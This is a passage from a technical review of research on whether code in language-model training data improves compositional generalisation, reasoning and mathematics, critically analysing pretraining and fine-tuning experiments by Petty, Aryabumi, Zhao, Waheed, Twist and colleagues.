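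Kim and colleagues used mathematics as a contrast to code because it is also highly structured. At 34 billion parameters, Llemma, a version of Code Llama trained further on mathematics, got 47.9% of the changed boxes right, compared with 45.5% for Code Llama. A version of Mistral fine-tuned on solutions to mathematical problems scored 38.3% overall, below the original model's 45.7%.

This is weak evidence that code is better than mathematics. The solutions used to train Mistral came to only 1.5 gigabytes, far less than Code Llama's 500 billion tokens. The models trained on much more mathematics had already been trained on code. Mathematics might have helped a model without prior code training, but the researchers had no such model with a comparable amount of mathematical training.

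### Reasoning and decisions

Ma, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?*, pretrained one model themselves, so their study is partly controlled. They compared PanGu, an existing Chinese language model with 2.6 billion parameters, with a model of the same size that they trained on Python and text from sources similar to PanGu's. The model trained on code scored higher on all four reasoning tests that did not involve programming, by 0.1 percentage points on science questions, 1.7 on law, 3.9 on analogies and 4.5 on logic.

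These differences are small. The 4.5 points on the logic test apparently correspond to a single question, since all the scores are consistent with a 22-question test. The model with code had also trained on more tokens, about 42 billion compared with about 26.5 billion for PanGu, and its vocabulary was three times as large. Petty and colleagues note that the number of attention heads and some training settings differed too. Any of these could account for a few points.

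Ma and colleagues also put worked explanations of the science and analogy questions in the prompt. Both models improved greatly, and the one trained with code stayed ahead, by 1.5 points on science and 3.3 on analogies. They took this as a sign that code helps a model use chains of thought. But the lead on analogies had been slightly larger without the explanations, and the models only had to read the reasoning, not produce it.

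Some scores fell with code training. On a reading-comprehension test that asked for a phrase from a passage, the score for overlap with the correct phrase fell from 15.3 to 8.7. Accuracy also fell by one to two points on two tests of whether one sentence follows from another. None of the tests held out combinations of known parts, so the study provides evidence about reasoning and language tasks in general, not compositional generalisation specifically.

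In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) compared 35 models on seven experiments from cognitive psychology, such as choosing between slot machines or deciding when to stop inflating a balloon. They used a regression to estimate how strongly each feature of a model, such as its size or training on code, predicted its results, accounting for some models being versions of others. Larger models did better, but training on code did not significantly improve average performance.

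It also did not affect how much a model used knowledge of its surroundings to plan. In the experiment that measured this, a spaceship usually reaches the planet the player chooses but sometimes lands on another. A player might choose planet Y, land on X by accident and find treasure there. A player who understands that the spaceship usually goes where it is sent will choose X next time, whereas one who only repeats rewarded choices will choose Y again.

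The null result is weaker evidence than one would expect from 35 models, because Coda-Forno and colleagues classed only three of them as trained on code, all versions of Code Llama. They counted the rest as not trained on code, including text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had built on a code model, and Llama 2, whose training data were about 4% code by Mueller and colleagues' estimate. The regression therefore compared one family of models specialised in code with others that had often been trained on some code. The experiments also tested only decisions under uncertainty, and training on code could improve composition without affecting those.

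### Why a better score cannot be credited to code

Petty and colleagues identify two limits that apply even to well-matched pairs such as Llama 2 and Code Llama. The version with code has had more training overall, and each pair includes only two amounts of code, so researchers cannot see how performance changes as the amount rises. Developers of commercial models also may not disclose what the training data contained.

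Kim and colleagues found gains in the code versions of three model families from different developers, which makes coincidence less likely and a quirk of one company's training an unlikely explanation. But every code version in their study had also had additional training, and repeating the comparison across families cannot separate the effect of code from the effect of more training.

Existing models are more useful for testing sweeping claims, which a single counterexample can refute. CodeT5 failed on add-jump, so pretraining mostly on code does not guarantee that a model can use a new verb in familiar constructions. T5 and the German-to-French model matched CodeT5's score on COGS, so a model can reach that score without pretraining mostly on code. Showing that code gives a benefit that ordinary text does not would require another version of the same model, trained for just as long on ordinary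 text, and none of these studies had one.

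## Pretraining experiments that vary the share of code

To isolate the effect of code, researchers need models that differ only in how much code they trained on, so they have to pretrain each model from scratch, which is expensive. Petty and colleagues did this with small models and tested them on new combinations of known parts. They estimate that repeating their pretraining would take about 750 days on a single TPU, Google's AI chip. Two other experiments used models of up to 2.8 billion parameters but tested them only on general benchmarks.

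### Replacing text with code, or adding code to text

Petty and colleagues took their text from C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, and their code from public repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. If $m$ is the share of code and $N$ is the total number of tokens, a training set contains $mN$ tokens of code and $(1-m)N$ of text. They increased $m$ in two ways.

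In the *competitive* setting, every model trains on 132 billion tokens, and *m* ranges from 0 to 90%. At 30% code, the model sees 39.6 billion tokens of code and 92.4 billion of text. This setting compares the value of code and text for a fixed amount of compute. However, if a score falls, the cause may be that the model saw less text.

In the *additive* setting, every model sees the same 132 billion tokens of text, and the code comes on top:

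$$N=\frac{132\text{ billion}}{1-m}$$

A code share of 30% now requires 188.6 billion tokens, of which 56.6 billion are code. At 50%, the highest share in this setting, the total is 264 billion. Every model trains on the same amount of text, but models with more code train for longer, so Petty and colleagues also trained text-only baselines with the same total number of tokens as each mixture.

All the models were transformers with 374 million parameters. The researchers trained five on each mixture, starting from different random weights, and mixed code and text throughout training. They left comments in the code, so they can't separate the effect of code from the effect of the English inside it. They then fine-tuned each model on COGS, COGS-vf and English Passivization, and measured exact-match accuracy on the held-out combinations.

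### Gains on logical forms

For each test, Petty and colleagues fitted a straight line to the scores:

$$\hat{y}=\hat{\alpha}+\hat{\beta}m$$

Here $\hat{\alpha}$ is the estimated accuracy without code and $\hat{\beta}$ is the slope, the predicted change in accuracy as the code share goes from 0 to 100%. The slopes for structural generalisation on COGS-vf were 0.147 in the competitive setting and 0.165 in the additive one. A move from 0% to 30% code therefore predicts gains of

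$$0.3\times0.147=0.044\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3\times0.165=0.050$$

or 4.4 and 5.0 percentage points. The table applies the same calculation to all the tests. Each cell gives the fitted accuracy in per cent at 0% and 30% code, with the slope in brackets. The last column is for the text-only baselines, where extra text takes the place of the added code.

| Test items | Code replaces text | Code added | Text added instead |
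|---|---|---|---|
| COGS-vf, structural | 18.6 → 23.0 (0.147) | 16.2 → 21.2 (0.165) | 17.0 → 15.6 (−0.048) |
| COGS-vf, lexical | 97.0 → 97.4 (0.014) | 97.1 → 97.9 (0.025) | 97.0 → 97.7 (0.024) |
| COGS, structural | 0.9 → 1.2 (0.009) | 1.0 → 1.2 (0.007) | 0.7 → 0.7 (0.000) |
| COGS, lexical | 93.2 → 93.9 (0.022) | 93.5 → 94.4 (0.030) | 93.5 → 94.2 (0.024) |
| English Passivization | 89.4 → 76.9 (−0.416) | 77.5 → 69.6 (−0.263) | 91.3 → 85.5 (−0.193) |

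The first row is the best evidence for the code hypothesis so far. Adding code raised structural accuracy on COGS-vf, while adding the same amount of text lowered it slightly, so longer training does not explain the gain. Every model also got 100% on an ordinary test of familiar combinations, which means that the improvement appeared only on new ones. (With scores already at 100%, though, the ordinary test could not have shown an improvement.)

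The effect is small. At 30% code, the models still fail on more than three quarters of the structural items. Because 18 of the 21 types of test case are lexical, the overall COGS-vf score in the competitive setting would rise only from 85.8% to 86.8%.

The predicted gain is also uncertain. The three lines in each row should start at the same point, because a training set with 0% code is the same 132 billion tokens of text in each case. For structural items on COGS-vf they start at 18.6%, 16.2% and 17.0%, a spread of about half the predicted gain. Petty and colleagues give no standard errors for the slopes. They do report R², which normally measures how well a line accounts for the data, but they give a value of 1.000 for a line with a slope of 0.000, where one would expect a value near zero. This leaves little basis for judging the fit. A gain in both settings makes it fairly likely that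 code helped, but the gain could easily be a few points larger or smaller.

The structural score is an equally weighted average over three types of item. A rise of 4.4 points in the average could come from a rise of about 13 points on one type and none on the others. The published slopes do not separate the three types, so it is unclear whether code helped the models use phrases in new positions or handle deeper nesting.

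On lexical items, code had no clear advantage over text. Adding either raised accuracy by less than one percentage point at the 30% mark. This goes against the expectation that code should help mostly with new words in familiar structures, because programmers constantly invent new names. But the models already got 93% to 97% of these items right, so there was little room for improvement.

Structural accuracy on COGS stayed near 1% whatever the models had trained on. COGS and COGS-vf contain the same sentences, so a model that had become better at combining phrases might be expected to improve on both. However, the numbered variables in COGS make structural items difficult for reasons that have little to do with meaning, and could have hidden an improvement. The evidence for a structural gain therefore comes only from COGS-vf, whose notation looks more like code than that of COGS.

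A move from 0% to 30% code is also larger than most choices developers face. According to *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), code makes up 6.1%, 7.1% and 12.0% of the first-stage training data for the open models Marin, OLMo3 and SmolLM3. In the standard mixture of *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025), 19.9% of documents contain code. If the competitive slope applied to such models, raising the share of code from Marin's 6.1% to SmolLM3's 12.0% would add about 0.9 points to structural accuracy on COGS-vf.

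### What balanced brackets rule out

Petty and colleagues tested whether practice with brackets explained the gain by counting the outputs in which every opening bracket had a matching closing one. In the competitive setting, the fitted share of balanced outputs on structural COGS-vf items fell slightly, from 65.3% with no code to 64.3% with 30% code, while accuracy rose. They concluded that code had improved the models' assignment of words to roles, such as making "cake" the thing eaten, rather than the form of their outputs.

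Combining the two sets of fitted lines strengthens the argument. Every correct output has balanced brackets, so dividing accuracy by the share of outputs that are balanced gives the share of balanced outputs that are correct.

| Structural items, COGS-vf | Balanced (%) | Correct (%) | Correct among balanced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, 0% code | 65.3 | 18.6 | 28.5 |
| Competitive, 30% code | 64.3 | 23.0 | 35.8 |
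| Additive, 0% code | 63.2 | 16.2 | 25.6 |
| Additive, 30% code | 64.7 | 21.2 | 32.7 |
| Text added instead, same total | 61.8 | 15.6 | 25.2 |

The last column rises by about seven points in both settings, but it would have stayed the same if code had only taught the models to close brackets. In the additive setting, better bracket closing does explain a small part of the difference between code and text. At 50% code, 65.7% of outputs are balanced, against 59.2% for the text-only baseline. If the baseline had balanced its outputs as often, and the same share of balanced outputs had been correct, its accuracy would have risen by about 1.6 points, compared with the actual gap of 9.9 points.

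But balanced brackets are a very weak sign of a well-formed output. For "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed", the correct answer is

```
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on = *bed))
```

All three of these wrong answers would pass the bracket check:

```
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *bed(nmod.on = *cake))
eat(agent = hedgehog, theme = *cake)
eat(agent hedgehog, theme = *cake(nmod.on *bed))
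```

The first swaps the cake and the bed, which is an error of meaning. The second leaves out the bed. The third has the right words in the right places but is missing two equals signs, which is only an error of notation. If code reduced errors of the third kind, accuracy would rise but the share of balanced outputs would not change.

The check does not address other resemblances. For example, `agent = hedgehog` has the same form as a *keyword argument* in Python, which passes a value to a function by name. Programmers often write such arguments inside nested calls. Code may therefore have taught the models to put a name after an equals sign, to separate arguments with commas, or to continue a long nested expression without dropping a level. The last is close to structural generalisation, but a model might do it only when the output looks like a function call.

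A better test would keep the nesting but remove the resemblance to code, for example by writing the meaning as an indented outline in plain words. Petty and colleagues did not run such a test, and their only task with outputs unlike code was English Passivization.

### A decline when the output is English

More code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones. In the competitive setting, the trend line for accuracy falls from 89.4% with no code to 76.9% with 30% code. This loss of 12.5 points is nearly three times the gain on structural COGS-vf items. Accuracy also fell in the additive setting, where adding code did not reduce the amount of text.

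Code should have helped here too if it taught composition in a form that models could use anywhere. The result is consistent with the gain on COGS-vf depending on outputs that look like code. Petty and colleagues suggest that code weakens the models' assumptions about language because natural language makes up a smaller part of their training, even when the total amount of text stays the same.

Part of the decline is unrelated to code, however, because adding only text also lowered accuracy, by 5.8 points at the 30% mark. It is not clear why. At that point the text-only line is still 15.9 points above the line for added code, but much of this gap comes from where the lines start. The three lines start at 89.4%, 77.5% and 91.3%, even though all three starting points represent the same code-free models, so a straight line must fit at least one set of scores badly. The low start of the line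 for added code would make sense if even a little code reduced accuracy sharply and further code had a smaller effect.

Exact matching also doesn't show what kind of error a model made. To turn "our vultures admired her walrus above some zebra" into the passive, a model must handle the nested phrase "above some zebra", but it must also write "was admired by" and copy every other word correctly. The more forgiving check, whether the right noun phrase had moved to the front, would show whether the models trained on code had learned a worse rule or just wrote less accurate English.

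### Arithmetic, general knowledge and BigBench

Petty and colleagues also tested the models on BigBench, a collection of 204 varied tasks, leaving out those about programming. They gave the models no examples and did not fine-tune them for the tasks.

Code helped with multiple-choice arithmetic, especially with longer numbers. For five-digit numbers, the line rises from 24.8% with no code to 28.4% at 30% code in the competitive setting, and from 19.0% to 30.9% in the additive setting. In the competitive setting, accuracy peaked at 40% to 50% code and then fell. The published slopes for arithmetic do not include the text-only baselines, so some of the larger gain in the additive setting may come from longer training.

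These scores are low enough for guessing to matter. One of the questions is "What is 68824 times 42716?", and its seven possible answers include "banana" and "house". A model that rejected those two and guessed among the five numbers would be right 20% of the time. Code may have made the models better at spotting a plausible number without making them better at multiplying.

Performance fell on other tasks. At 30% code in the competitive setting, the fitted score falls by 2.5 points on general knowledge ("How many legs do horses have?") and by 2.8 points on finding the shared meaning in words such as "pyre" and "pyrotechnics". Petty and colleagues also report that code harmed performance on a task about indirect answers in both settings, but the task's slope in the additive setting is slightly positive (0.006).

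With so many tasks, accuracy will rise with the code share on some and fall on others by chance. To check for this, the researchers shuffled the code shares within each task and refitted the slopes. Shuffling breaks any link between code and accuracy, so the new slopes reflect chance alone. They then pooled the real and shuffled slopes, split the pool at random 10,000 times, and counted how often a split produced a difference as large as the real one.

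For multiple-choice tasks in the competitive setting, the real slopes were much more spread out than the shuffled ones (p = 0.0002), and their upper quartile was higher (p = 0.006). The average slope, lower quartile and skew did not differ significantly. Code therefore changed performance by more than chance would, and seems to have clearly helped some tasks, but the test provides no good evidence that it helped on average. Petty and colleagues write that code tends to improve performance on BigBench in aggregate, which is a stronger claim than the test supports.

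They ran the test on five statistics for each combination of two settings and two kinds of question, which makes 20 comparisons. The usual correction for 20 comparisons would lower the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0025. The wider spread is still significant at that threshold, but the higher upper quartile is not.

### Adding code early, late or throughout

A larger experiment varied when code appeared in training as well as how much there was. In *To Code, or Not to Code?*, Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) pretrained 64 models of 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters at the AI company Cohere. They measured "natural language reasoning" as the average of 11 benchmarks and "world knowledge" as the average of two sets of factual questions.

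They first trained six small models on 200 billion tokens each, with code shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 100%. As in Petty's competitive setting, code replaced text. The reasoning score was highest at 25% code, 3.4% above the score without code, and stayed high up to 75%. With only code, it was 18.3% below the text-only score. The world knowledge score fell by 3.4% at 25% code, by 31% at 75% and by 86% at 100%. These changes in score are relative. Another of their text-only models scored about 49, and a 3.4% gain on that score would be 1.7 points. With only one model at each share, a difference of that size could be due to chance.

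The gains were larger when code came first. Each small model in the next table had trained on 400 billion tokens before a final phase of 40 billion more. For the two models that began with either a half-code mixture or only code and then moved to text, the text stage still contained 10% code.

| Training before the final phase | Code share | Reasoning | Knowledge | Reasoning after final phase | Knowledge after final phase |
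|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0% | 49.0 | 9.5 | 54.1 | 11.1 |
| Half code throughout | 50% | 51.8 | 8.1 | 53.2 | 11.1 |
| Half code, then mostly text | 30% | 53.0 | 9.9 | 54.9 | 10.9 |
| All code, then mostly text | 55% | 53.3 | 9.5 | 52.1 | 10.3 |

Aryabumi and colleagues' main result compares the model in the third row with the one in the first, before the final phase. The third model's relative gains were 8.2% in reasoning and 4.2% in world knowledge, or 4.0 and 0.4 points. It also trained in two stages, whereas the text-only model trained in one. No model trained on text alone in two stages, so part of the advantage may come from restarting training with a fresh learning-rate schedule (which controls how much each update changes the weights).

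The final phase, or *cooldown*, gradually reduces the learning rate and uses more high-quality data. For all four models, it contained 20% code, along with text, mathematics and instruction-following examples. After the cooldown, the text-only model was 0.8 points behind the best model in reasoning and 0.2 points ahead of it in knowledge. Almost all the advantage from 120 billion tokens of earlier code had disappeared after the text-only model saw eight billion tokens of code and 32 billion tokens of other high-quality data.

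It is hard to say how much of this recovery came from the code, because the table has no code-free cooldown for the text-only model. Aryabumi and colleagues did try one on the model in the third row. It did not improve reasoning, while the cooldown with code raised it by 3.6%. That suggests a small amount of code at the end can help reasoning a lot, but this model had already trained on plenty of code. One model also lost 1.2 points in reasoning during the cooldown while the others gained, so differences of about a point are not very reliable.

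The researchers evaluated free-form writing by having another language model compare the models' answers to 200 open-ended prompts. After the cooldown, the model from the third row won 37.7% of comparisons with the text-only model and lost 33.7%, a difference of about eight prompts.

At 2.8 billion parameters, too, the two models that moved on to mostly text did better than the one trained on half code throughout, by 6.1% and 6.9%. These gains show that following code with text helped, but not how code compares with text alone, because all three models had trained on a lot of code.

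### What counted as code

The code in these experiments included a good deal of prose. When Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model on code before moving it to text, 20% of that "code" was in *markup* languages, which mostly describe how documents look or how data is arranged. Over half of the markup documents were in Markdown, which programmers use for instructions and notes. A Markdown file may be ordinary English with a few symbols for headings and lists:

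```
# Installing the program
Download the file, then open it and **restart** your computer.
```

Such a file contains no functions, variables or nested calls, so it can hardly teach a model how programs reuse their parts. YAML and JSON, which made up about a fifth of the markup documents, contain nested structure, but they store data and usually don't compute anything.

Aryabumi and colleagues trained models only on code and varied the kind of code. Each variant replaced part of the ordinary code with another kind. The figures are relative to a model trained only on ordinary code.

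| Replacement | Share of training data | Reasoning | Writing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markup | 20% | +2.8% | −15.7% |
| Discussions, notebooks and questions with answers | 15% | +6.3% | −9.4% |
| Generated Python problems with verified solutions | 10% | +9.0% | +44.9% |

Markup and discussions raised the reasoning score and lowered the score for writing code. The reasoning score most likely rose because this data contains English. The reasoning benchmarks are in English, and when a model otherwise trains on code, its training data has English only in comments and similar places, so almost any English prose should help.

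The generated Python problems had a larger effect with less data, improving both scores. This suggests that quality matters, but the problems may also have included explanations in English, which outside researchers can't easily check because the data is proprietary. When the same data was part of the early training of a model that then moved to text, it improved reasoning by only about 2%, so most of its benefit for reasoning disappeared once the model had seen enough ordinary text.

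### Benchmarks that move in opposite directions

None of the 11 reasoning benchmarks holds out combinations of known parts from training. The tasks include answering yes-or-no questions about a passage, answering school science questions, completing stories and working out what "it" or "they" refers to. The experiment provides good evidence that some code can improve a general model, but very little evidence about compositional generalisation.

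An average over such different benchmarks can also hide losses. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) scored models with 240 million and one billion parameters on each of 20 benchmarks. They mainly wanted to learn whether scores after pretraining predict scores after fine-tuning, but they also calculated how the score on each benchmark varied with the code share.

One-billion-parameter models trained on more code tended to score lower on HellaSwag, which tests choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, and on PIQA, which tests knowledge of how to do practical things with objects. The correlation for PIQA was −0.77. For HellaSwag, Fan and colleagues give −0.94 in one place and −0.80 in another. Scores on SIQA, which tests understanding of people's motives and reactions, tended to rise with code, with a correlation of 0.51. Aryabumi's reasoning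 average includes both HellaSwag and SIQA, so a gain on SIQA could cancel a loss on HellaSwag.

Fan and colleagues suggest that code lacks descriptions of the physical world but supports more abstract reasoning. Their data can't establish this, because the amount of code never changed by itself. They used three mixtures:

| Code | Web text | Curated sources |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 65% | 10% |
| 35% | 45% | 20% |
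| 45% | 25% | 30% |

The curated sources include Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With *c* for the percentage of code, the other two shares are

$$\text{web}=115-2c,\qquad \text{curated}=c-15$$

Each share determines the others exactly, so a correlation of −0.77 with code is also a correlation of −0.77 with curated sources and of +0.77 with web text. The model with the most code had lost 40 percentage points of web text, which is full of everyday scenes and practical advice. That loss could easily explain the lower scores on HellaSwag and PIQA, and the curated sources could explain the rise on SIQA. No model was trained without code, so the results don't measure the effect of adding code between 0 and 25%, the range where Aryabumi and colleagues found their best reasoning score.

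The evidence for a rise on SIQA is weak. Fan and colleagues combined the three mixtures with three sources of web text, which gives nine models at each size. With nine points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, even before correcting for the number of benchmarks tested. The SIQA correlation of 0.51 is too weak to meet that threshold, while the declines on HellaSwag and PIQA do meet it. Correlations also don't measure the size of a change, so a benchmark score that fell by only half a point would still have a correlation of −1 if it fell in a straight line.

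Some effects changed sign with model size. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation with code was 0.12 at 240 million parameters and −0.68 at one billion. Filtering the web text for educational content raised the average on such inference tests by 5.0 points in the smaller models and lowered it by 4.4 points in the larger ones. Petty and colleagues' models have 374 million parameters, closer to the smaller size, so their slopes may not hold even at one billion.

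## Experiments on which part of code data matters

The "code" in a pretraining experiment usually includes comments, instructions and sometimes whole web pages, and any of them could cause an improvement in performance. To find out which part matters, researchers have separated programs from the prose around them, damaged programs in controlled ways, and sorted them by complexity or by the kind of computation they perform. Nearly all these researchers measured reasoning and general knowledge, so their results are only indirect evidence about compositional generalisation.

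### Pretraining with and without pure code

Zhao and colleagues built a corpus of about ten trillion tokens and separated *pure code* from *mixed code and text*. The pure code consists of executable functions, scripts and program segments, mostly from GitHub, without comments or explanations. The mixed data comes from notebooks, question-and-answer pages, Markdown documents and similar sources. The rest of the corpus is web text, mathematics, Wikipedia, books and multilingual text.

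The researchers pretrained one model on all of these domains and another on everything except the pure code. The model trained with pure code scored 14.38% lower on mathematics on average, and its scores on several hard benchmarks were lower by much more.

| Benchmark | Change when training includes pure code |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | +0.4% |
| CMath (also fairly simple problems) | −3% |
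| MathBench | −10.2% |
| CollegeMath | −12.5% |
| MATH | −22.6% |
| OlympiadBench | −47.2% |
| Minerva-Math | −71.5% |

These are evidently relative changes, which can look large when scores are low. In a smaller version of the experiment, the Minerva-Math score was 13.6% without pure code and 9.9% with it, a relative fall of 27% but apparently a difference of only ten questions.

Both models trained on the same number of tokens. To fill the space left by the missing code, Zhao and colleagues sampled more from every other domain in proportion, including mathematics. Suppose pure code had made up 20% of the training data and mathematics 10%. Without the code, the share of mathematics would rise to

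$$\frac{0.10}{1-0.20}=0.125$$

and the model would see a quarter more mathematics. Code may therefore have interfered with learning mathematics, or it may simply have taken up space that more mathematics would have filled. Zhao and colleagues describe their results as the effect of substituting one kind of data for another, and their appendix connects the decline to the smaller budget for mathematics. Scores certainly depend on that budget. In one of the smaller models, removing the mathematics domain cut accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, from 26.4% to 7.0%. A model in which web text alone replaced the code would have helped to separate the two explanations.

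The appendix also gives results for four smaller models. Each cell in the table shows percentage accuracy with pure code, then without it. The second column gives the mean across the seven or eight mathematics benchmarks with published scores. A *mixture-of-experts* model has several feed-forward networks in each layer and uses only some of them for each token, while a *dense* model uses all its weights for every token.

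| Model | Mathematics mean | MATH500 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of 32 experts | 33.8 / 35.9 | 26.4 / 33.6 | 10.2 / 9.3 |
| Mixture of 16 experts | 30.4 / 31.3 | 24.0 / 27.0 | 14.2 / 10.8 |
| Dense, 5 billion parameters | 42.5 / 43.9 | 38.0 / 45.4 | 15.6 / 12.9 |
| Dense, 1 billion parameters | 24.1 / 25.4 | 22.8 / 25.6 | 4.2 / 0.6 |

The average is lower with code in all four cases, but only by about one or two points, or 3% to 6% in relative terms. On OlympiadBench, the models with code did better every time, which is the opposite of the main result. Zhao and colleagues call the smaller experiments consistent with the larger one. They are consistent on the average and on MATH500, but they don't support the claim that code does the most harm on the hardest problems.

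The experiment doesn't test their view that mixed data explains much of the benefit earlier studies attributed to code, because both models trained on the mixed data. A test would have to remove the mixed data and keep the pure code.

The model trained without pure code still learned some programming. The five-billion-parameter version solved 25% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 49% for the version trained with pure code. The experiment therefore measures what pure code adds for a model that already learns some programming from notebooks and web pages. If code is useful because of its nesting and reuse, the mixed data may have supplied enough of both.

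The loss in mathematics is also compatible with a gain in composition. In Petty and colleagues' experiments, code raised scores on the structural part of COGS-vf and lowered them on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues did not run a comparable test, so their models might have shown the same gain on one.

### Mathematics laid out like code

Zhao and colleagues then looked for texts that would improve mathematical reasoning without harming programming. After filtering code-like passages out of ordinary web text, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish 200,000 samples of that text from 200,000 samples of code. They ran the classifier on the mathematics domain and selected the texts it scored as most similar to code, which they call *cognitive scaffolds*.

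Their example is the problem of finding all integers *n* such that *n*² + *n* + 1 divides *n*⁵ + *n*² + 1. The solution contains no program but is laid out like one, with headings such as "Step 2: Key modular reduction" and indented lines of algebra under each.

When scaffolds replaced part of the other mathematical data, the average mathematics score rose by 17.56%. OlympiadBench rose by 47.8%, CollegeMath by 30.1% and MATH by 23.2%, while GSM8K fell by 6.3% and CMath by 2%. Programming scores fell by only about 1%. This comparison avoids the main problem with the code experiment because the total amount of mathematical data stayed the same.

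The classifier had learned to recognise code, so the result could mean that code-like organisation is useful when the content is mathematical. But the selected texts were also more than five times as long as those in the original MATH corpus and had about 30% more steps in each derivation. Longer and more carefully explained solutions might help whatever their layout. Zhao and colleagues did not compare the scaffolds with equally long solutions written as ordinary paragraphs.

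Pure code has plenty of indentation and symbols but did not improve mathematics scores, so layout alone is probably not enough, at least for mathematics. The scaffolds combined layout with worked reasoning about the subject of the test.

### Damaging structure and damaging meaning

For *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs*, Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 120,000 programming instructions and had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write answers in ten programming languages, with an equal number in each. They then produced altered versions of this code and fine-tuned a separate model on each version. They did 3,331 fine-tuning runs in total, using models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

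The first experiment compared models fine-tuned on unaltered code, on 120,000 natural-language instructions, or on an equal mixture of the two with models that were not fine-tuned. Across 14 starting models, either code or the mixture gave the best result on 64% of natural-language tasks and 86% of mathematics and code-understanding tasks. Since two of the four options contained code, one of them would come first half the time by chance, so the advantage on natural-language tasks was modest.

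One of the original programs removes the vowels from a string and puts a dot before each consonant. The table shows how four of the alterations changed parts of this program and whether Waheed and colleagues classed each as damage to structure or to meaning.

| Alteration | Class | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove whitespace | Structure | `result.append('.' + char.lower())` | `result.append('.'+char.lower())` |
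| Convert to pseudocode | Structure | `if char not in vowels:` | `IF not vowel THEN` |
| Rename variables | Meaning | `if char not in vowels:` | `if var_4 not in var_2:` |
| Swap comments | Meaning | `# Read input` | `# Walking` |

The other structural alterations turned the program into a flowchart, a numbered list of instructions in English, or code in an invented language. The other alterations to meaning replaced keywords such as `if` with unrelated words, or removed, improved or falsified the comments.

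Nearly all the alterations lowered scores, and the structural ones lowered them more than the others did, especially on mathematics and code. This difference tended to grow with model size. Waheed and colleagues conclude that the structural properties of code are critical.

However, the two classes of alteration are not equally severe. Five of the eight alterations to meaning changed only the comments, and one of those five was an improvement. Four of the five structural alterations rewrote the whole answer. A larger rewrite could do more harm whether or not structure matters, and it can also change the kind of answer a model gives. For example, a model fine-tuned on flowcharts might produce a flowchart when asked for a program, and so score lower on code generation without having become worse at reasoning.

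Removing whitespace is also a doubtful test of structure, because for most of the data it damaged the spelling more than the structure. In Python, indentation shows which lines belong inside a loop or condition, so removing it destroys the nesting. Programs in the other nine languages keep the brackets that mark nesting but lose the separation between words, so `return result` becomes `returnresult`.

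Pseudocode and flowcharts counted as structural damage, but they often matched or beat the original code on tasks other than code generation. Models can therefore evidently benefit from descriptions of algorithms that can't be executed. This is probably because pseudocode and flowcharts keep the steps, loops and conditions while omitting the details of a programming language. They are also much shorter than the original code.

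The numbered English instructions generally gave the worst results. GPT-4o-mini wrote both these and the pseudocode, and both described the same programs in the same order. But pseudocode uses indentation to show that one condition is inside another, whereas a numbered list puts everything on one level. This contrast is the study's best evidence that explicit nesting matters, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that code helps only because it comes with explanatory prose. However, the lists also differ from pseudocode in wording and length, so nesting may not explain the whole difference in results.

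Code that was hard for people to read also remained competitive, including programs with invented keywords and absurd comments. Waheed and colleagues suggest that models exploit regular patterns that survive the corruption. But in half of these versions only the comments were wrong, so a model could still learn from the intact code. The starting models had also seen a lot of normal code in pretraining, and two passes through 120,000 examples, corrupted or not, may do little to change what they had learned about programs.

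The experiment also roughly tests a prediction from the work on meta-learning, that code should help more when its names are meaningless. Renaming variables was one of several alterations, nearly all of which lowered scores, so the results do not support the prediction. A direct test would need tasks that combine known parts in new ways. The benchmarks covered science questions, logic, arithmetic and similar tasks, and none held out such combinations.

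Differences between programming languages were small. Python was often best for natural-language tasks, perhaps because it reads more like English, and Java and Rust were often among the best for mathematics. Waheed and colleagues suggest that lower-level languages help with mathematics because they spell out more detail. But each language had only about 12,000 examples, and the ranking of languages varied from model to model.

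### Sorting programs by complexity

Twist and colleagues left the programs intact and sorted them by complexity. Their main measure, *cyclomatic complexity*, counts the independent paths through a program. For a single function, this is normally

$$\text{complexity}=1+\text{number of decision points}$$

where each `if` or loop adds a decision point. They also sorted programs by length, counting the lines that contain executable logic.

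One of the researchers' two datasets contains many solutions to the same programming problems, so the code varies while the task stays the same. The other contains problems whose solutions tend to be more complex when the problem is harder. The researchers used each dataset to make five training sets of increasing complexity and a control set that mixed all levels. Every set had 8,087 examples. They fine-tuned six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and averaged the scores on six reasoning benchmarks.

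They emphasise that a restricted range of complexity beat the mixed control in 83% of cases, or 20 of 24. But each of these cases compares the control with the best of five restricted sets. If complexity made no difference and the six scores varied only by chance, the control would come first one time in six. At least one restricted set would then beat it in

$$\frac{5}{6}=83\%$$

of cases, exactly the share that Twist and colleagues found. Their headline result therefore provides no evidence that restricting complexity helps.

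If complexity does matter, the best level seems to depend on the model. The three Qwen models tended to do best with the second-simplest set in one dataset and the most complex set in the other. Both sets had an average complexity of about 10, so the same property may have helped the models in each case. The Llama models mostly got worse as complexity rose, in several cases at every step from the simplest set to the most complex. With five sets, a decline at every step would happen by chance only 1 time in 120, so several of them are harder to attribute to chance. Mistral-7B did best with either very simple or very complex programs.

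Cyclomatic complexity also captures very little of what the code hypothesis is about. These two fragments have the same complexity:

```python
if hungry:
    eat()
if tired:
    sleep()
```

```python
if hungry:
    if tired:
        sleep()
```

Each contains two decisions, but only the second nests them. A chain of nested calls such as `twice(jump + twice(walk))` adds nothing to the count, however deep it goes. A set of highly complex programs might therefore contain many separate conditions but little nesting or reuse. Even if the differences between sets were reliable, the results could not show whether nesting or reuse helps.

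### Sorting programs by what they compute

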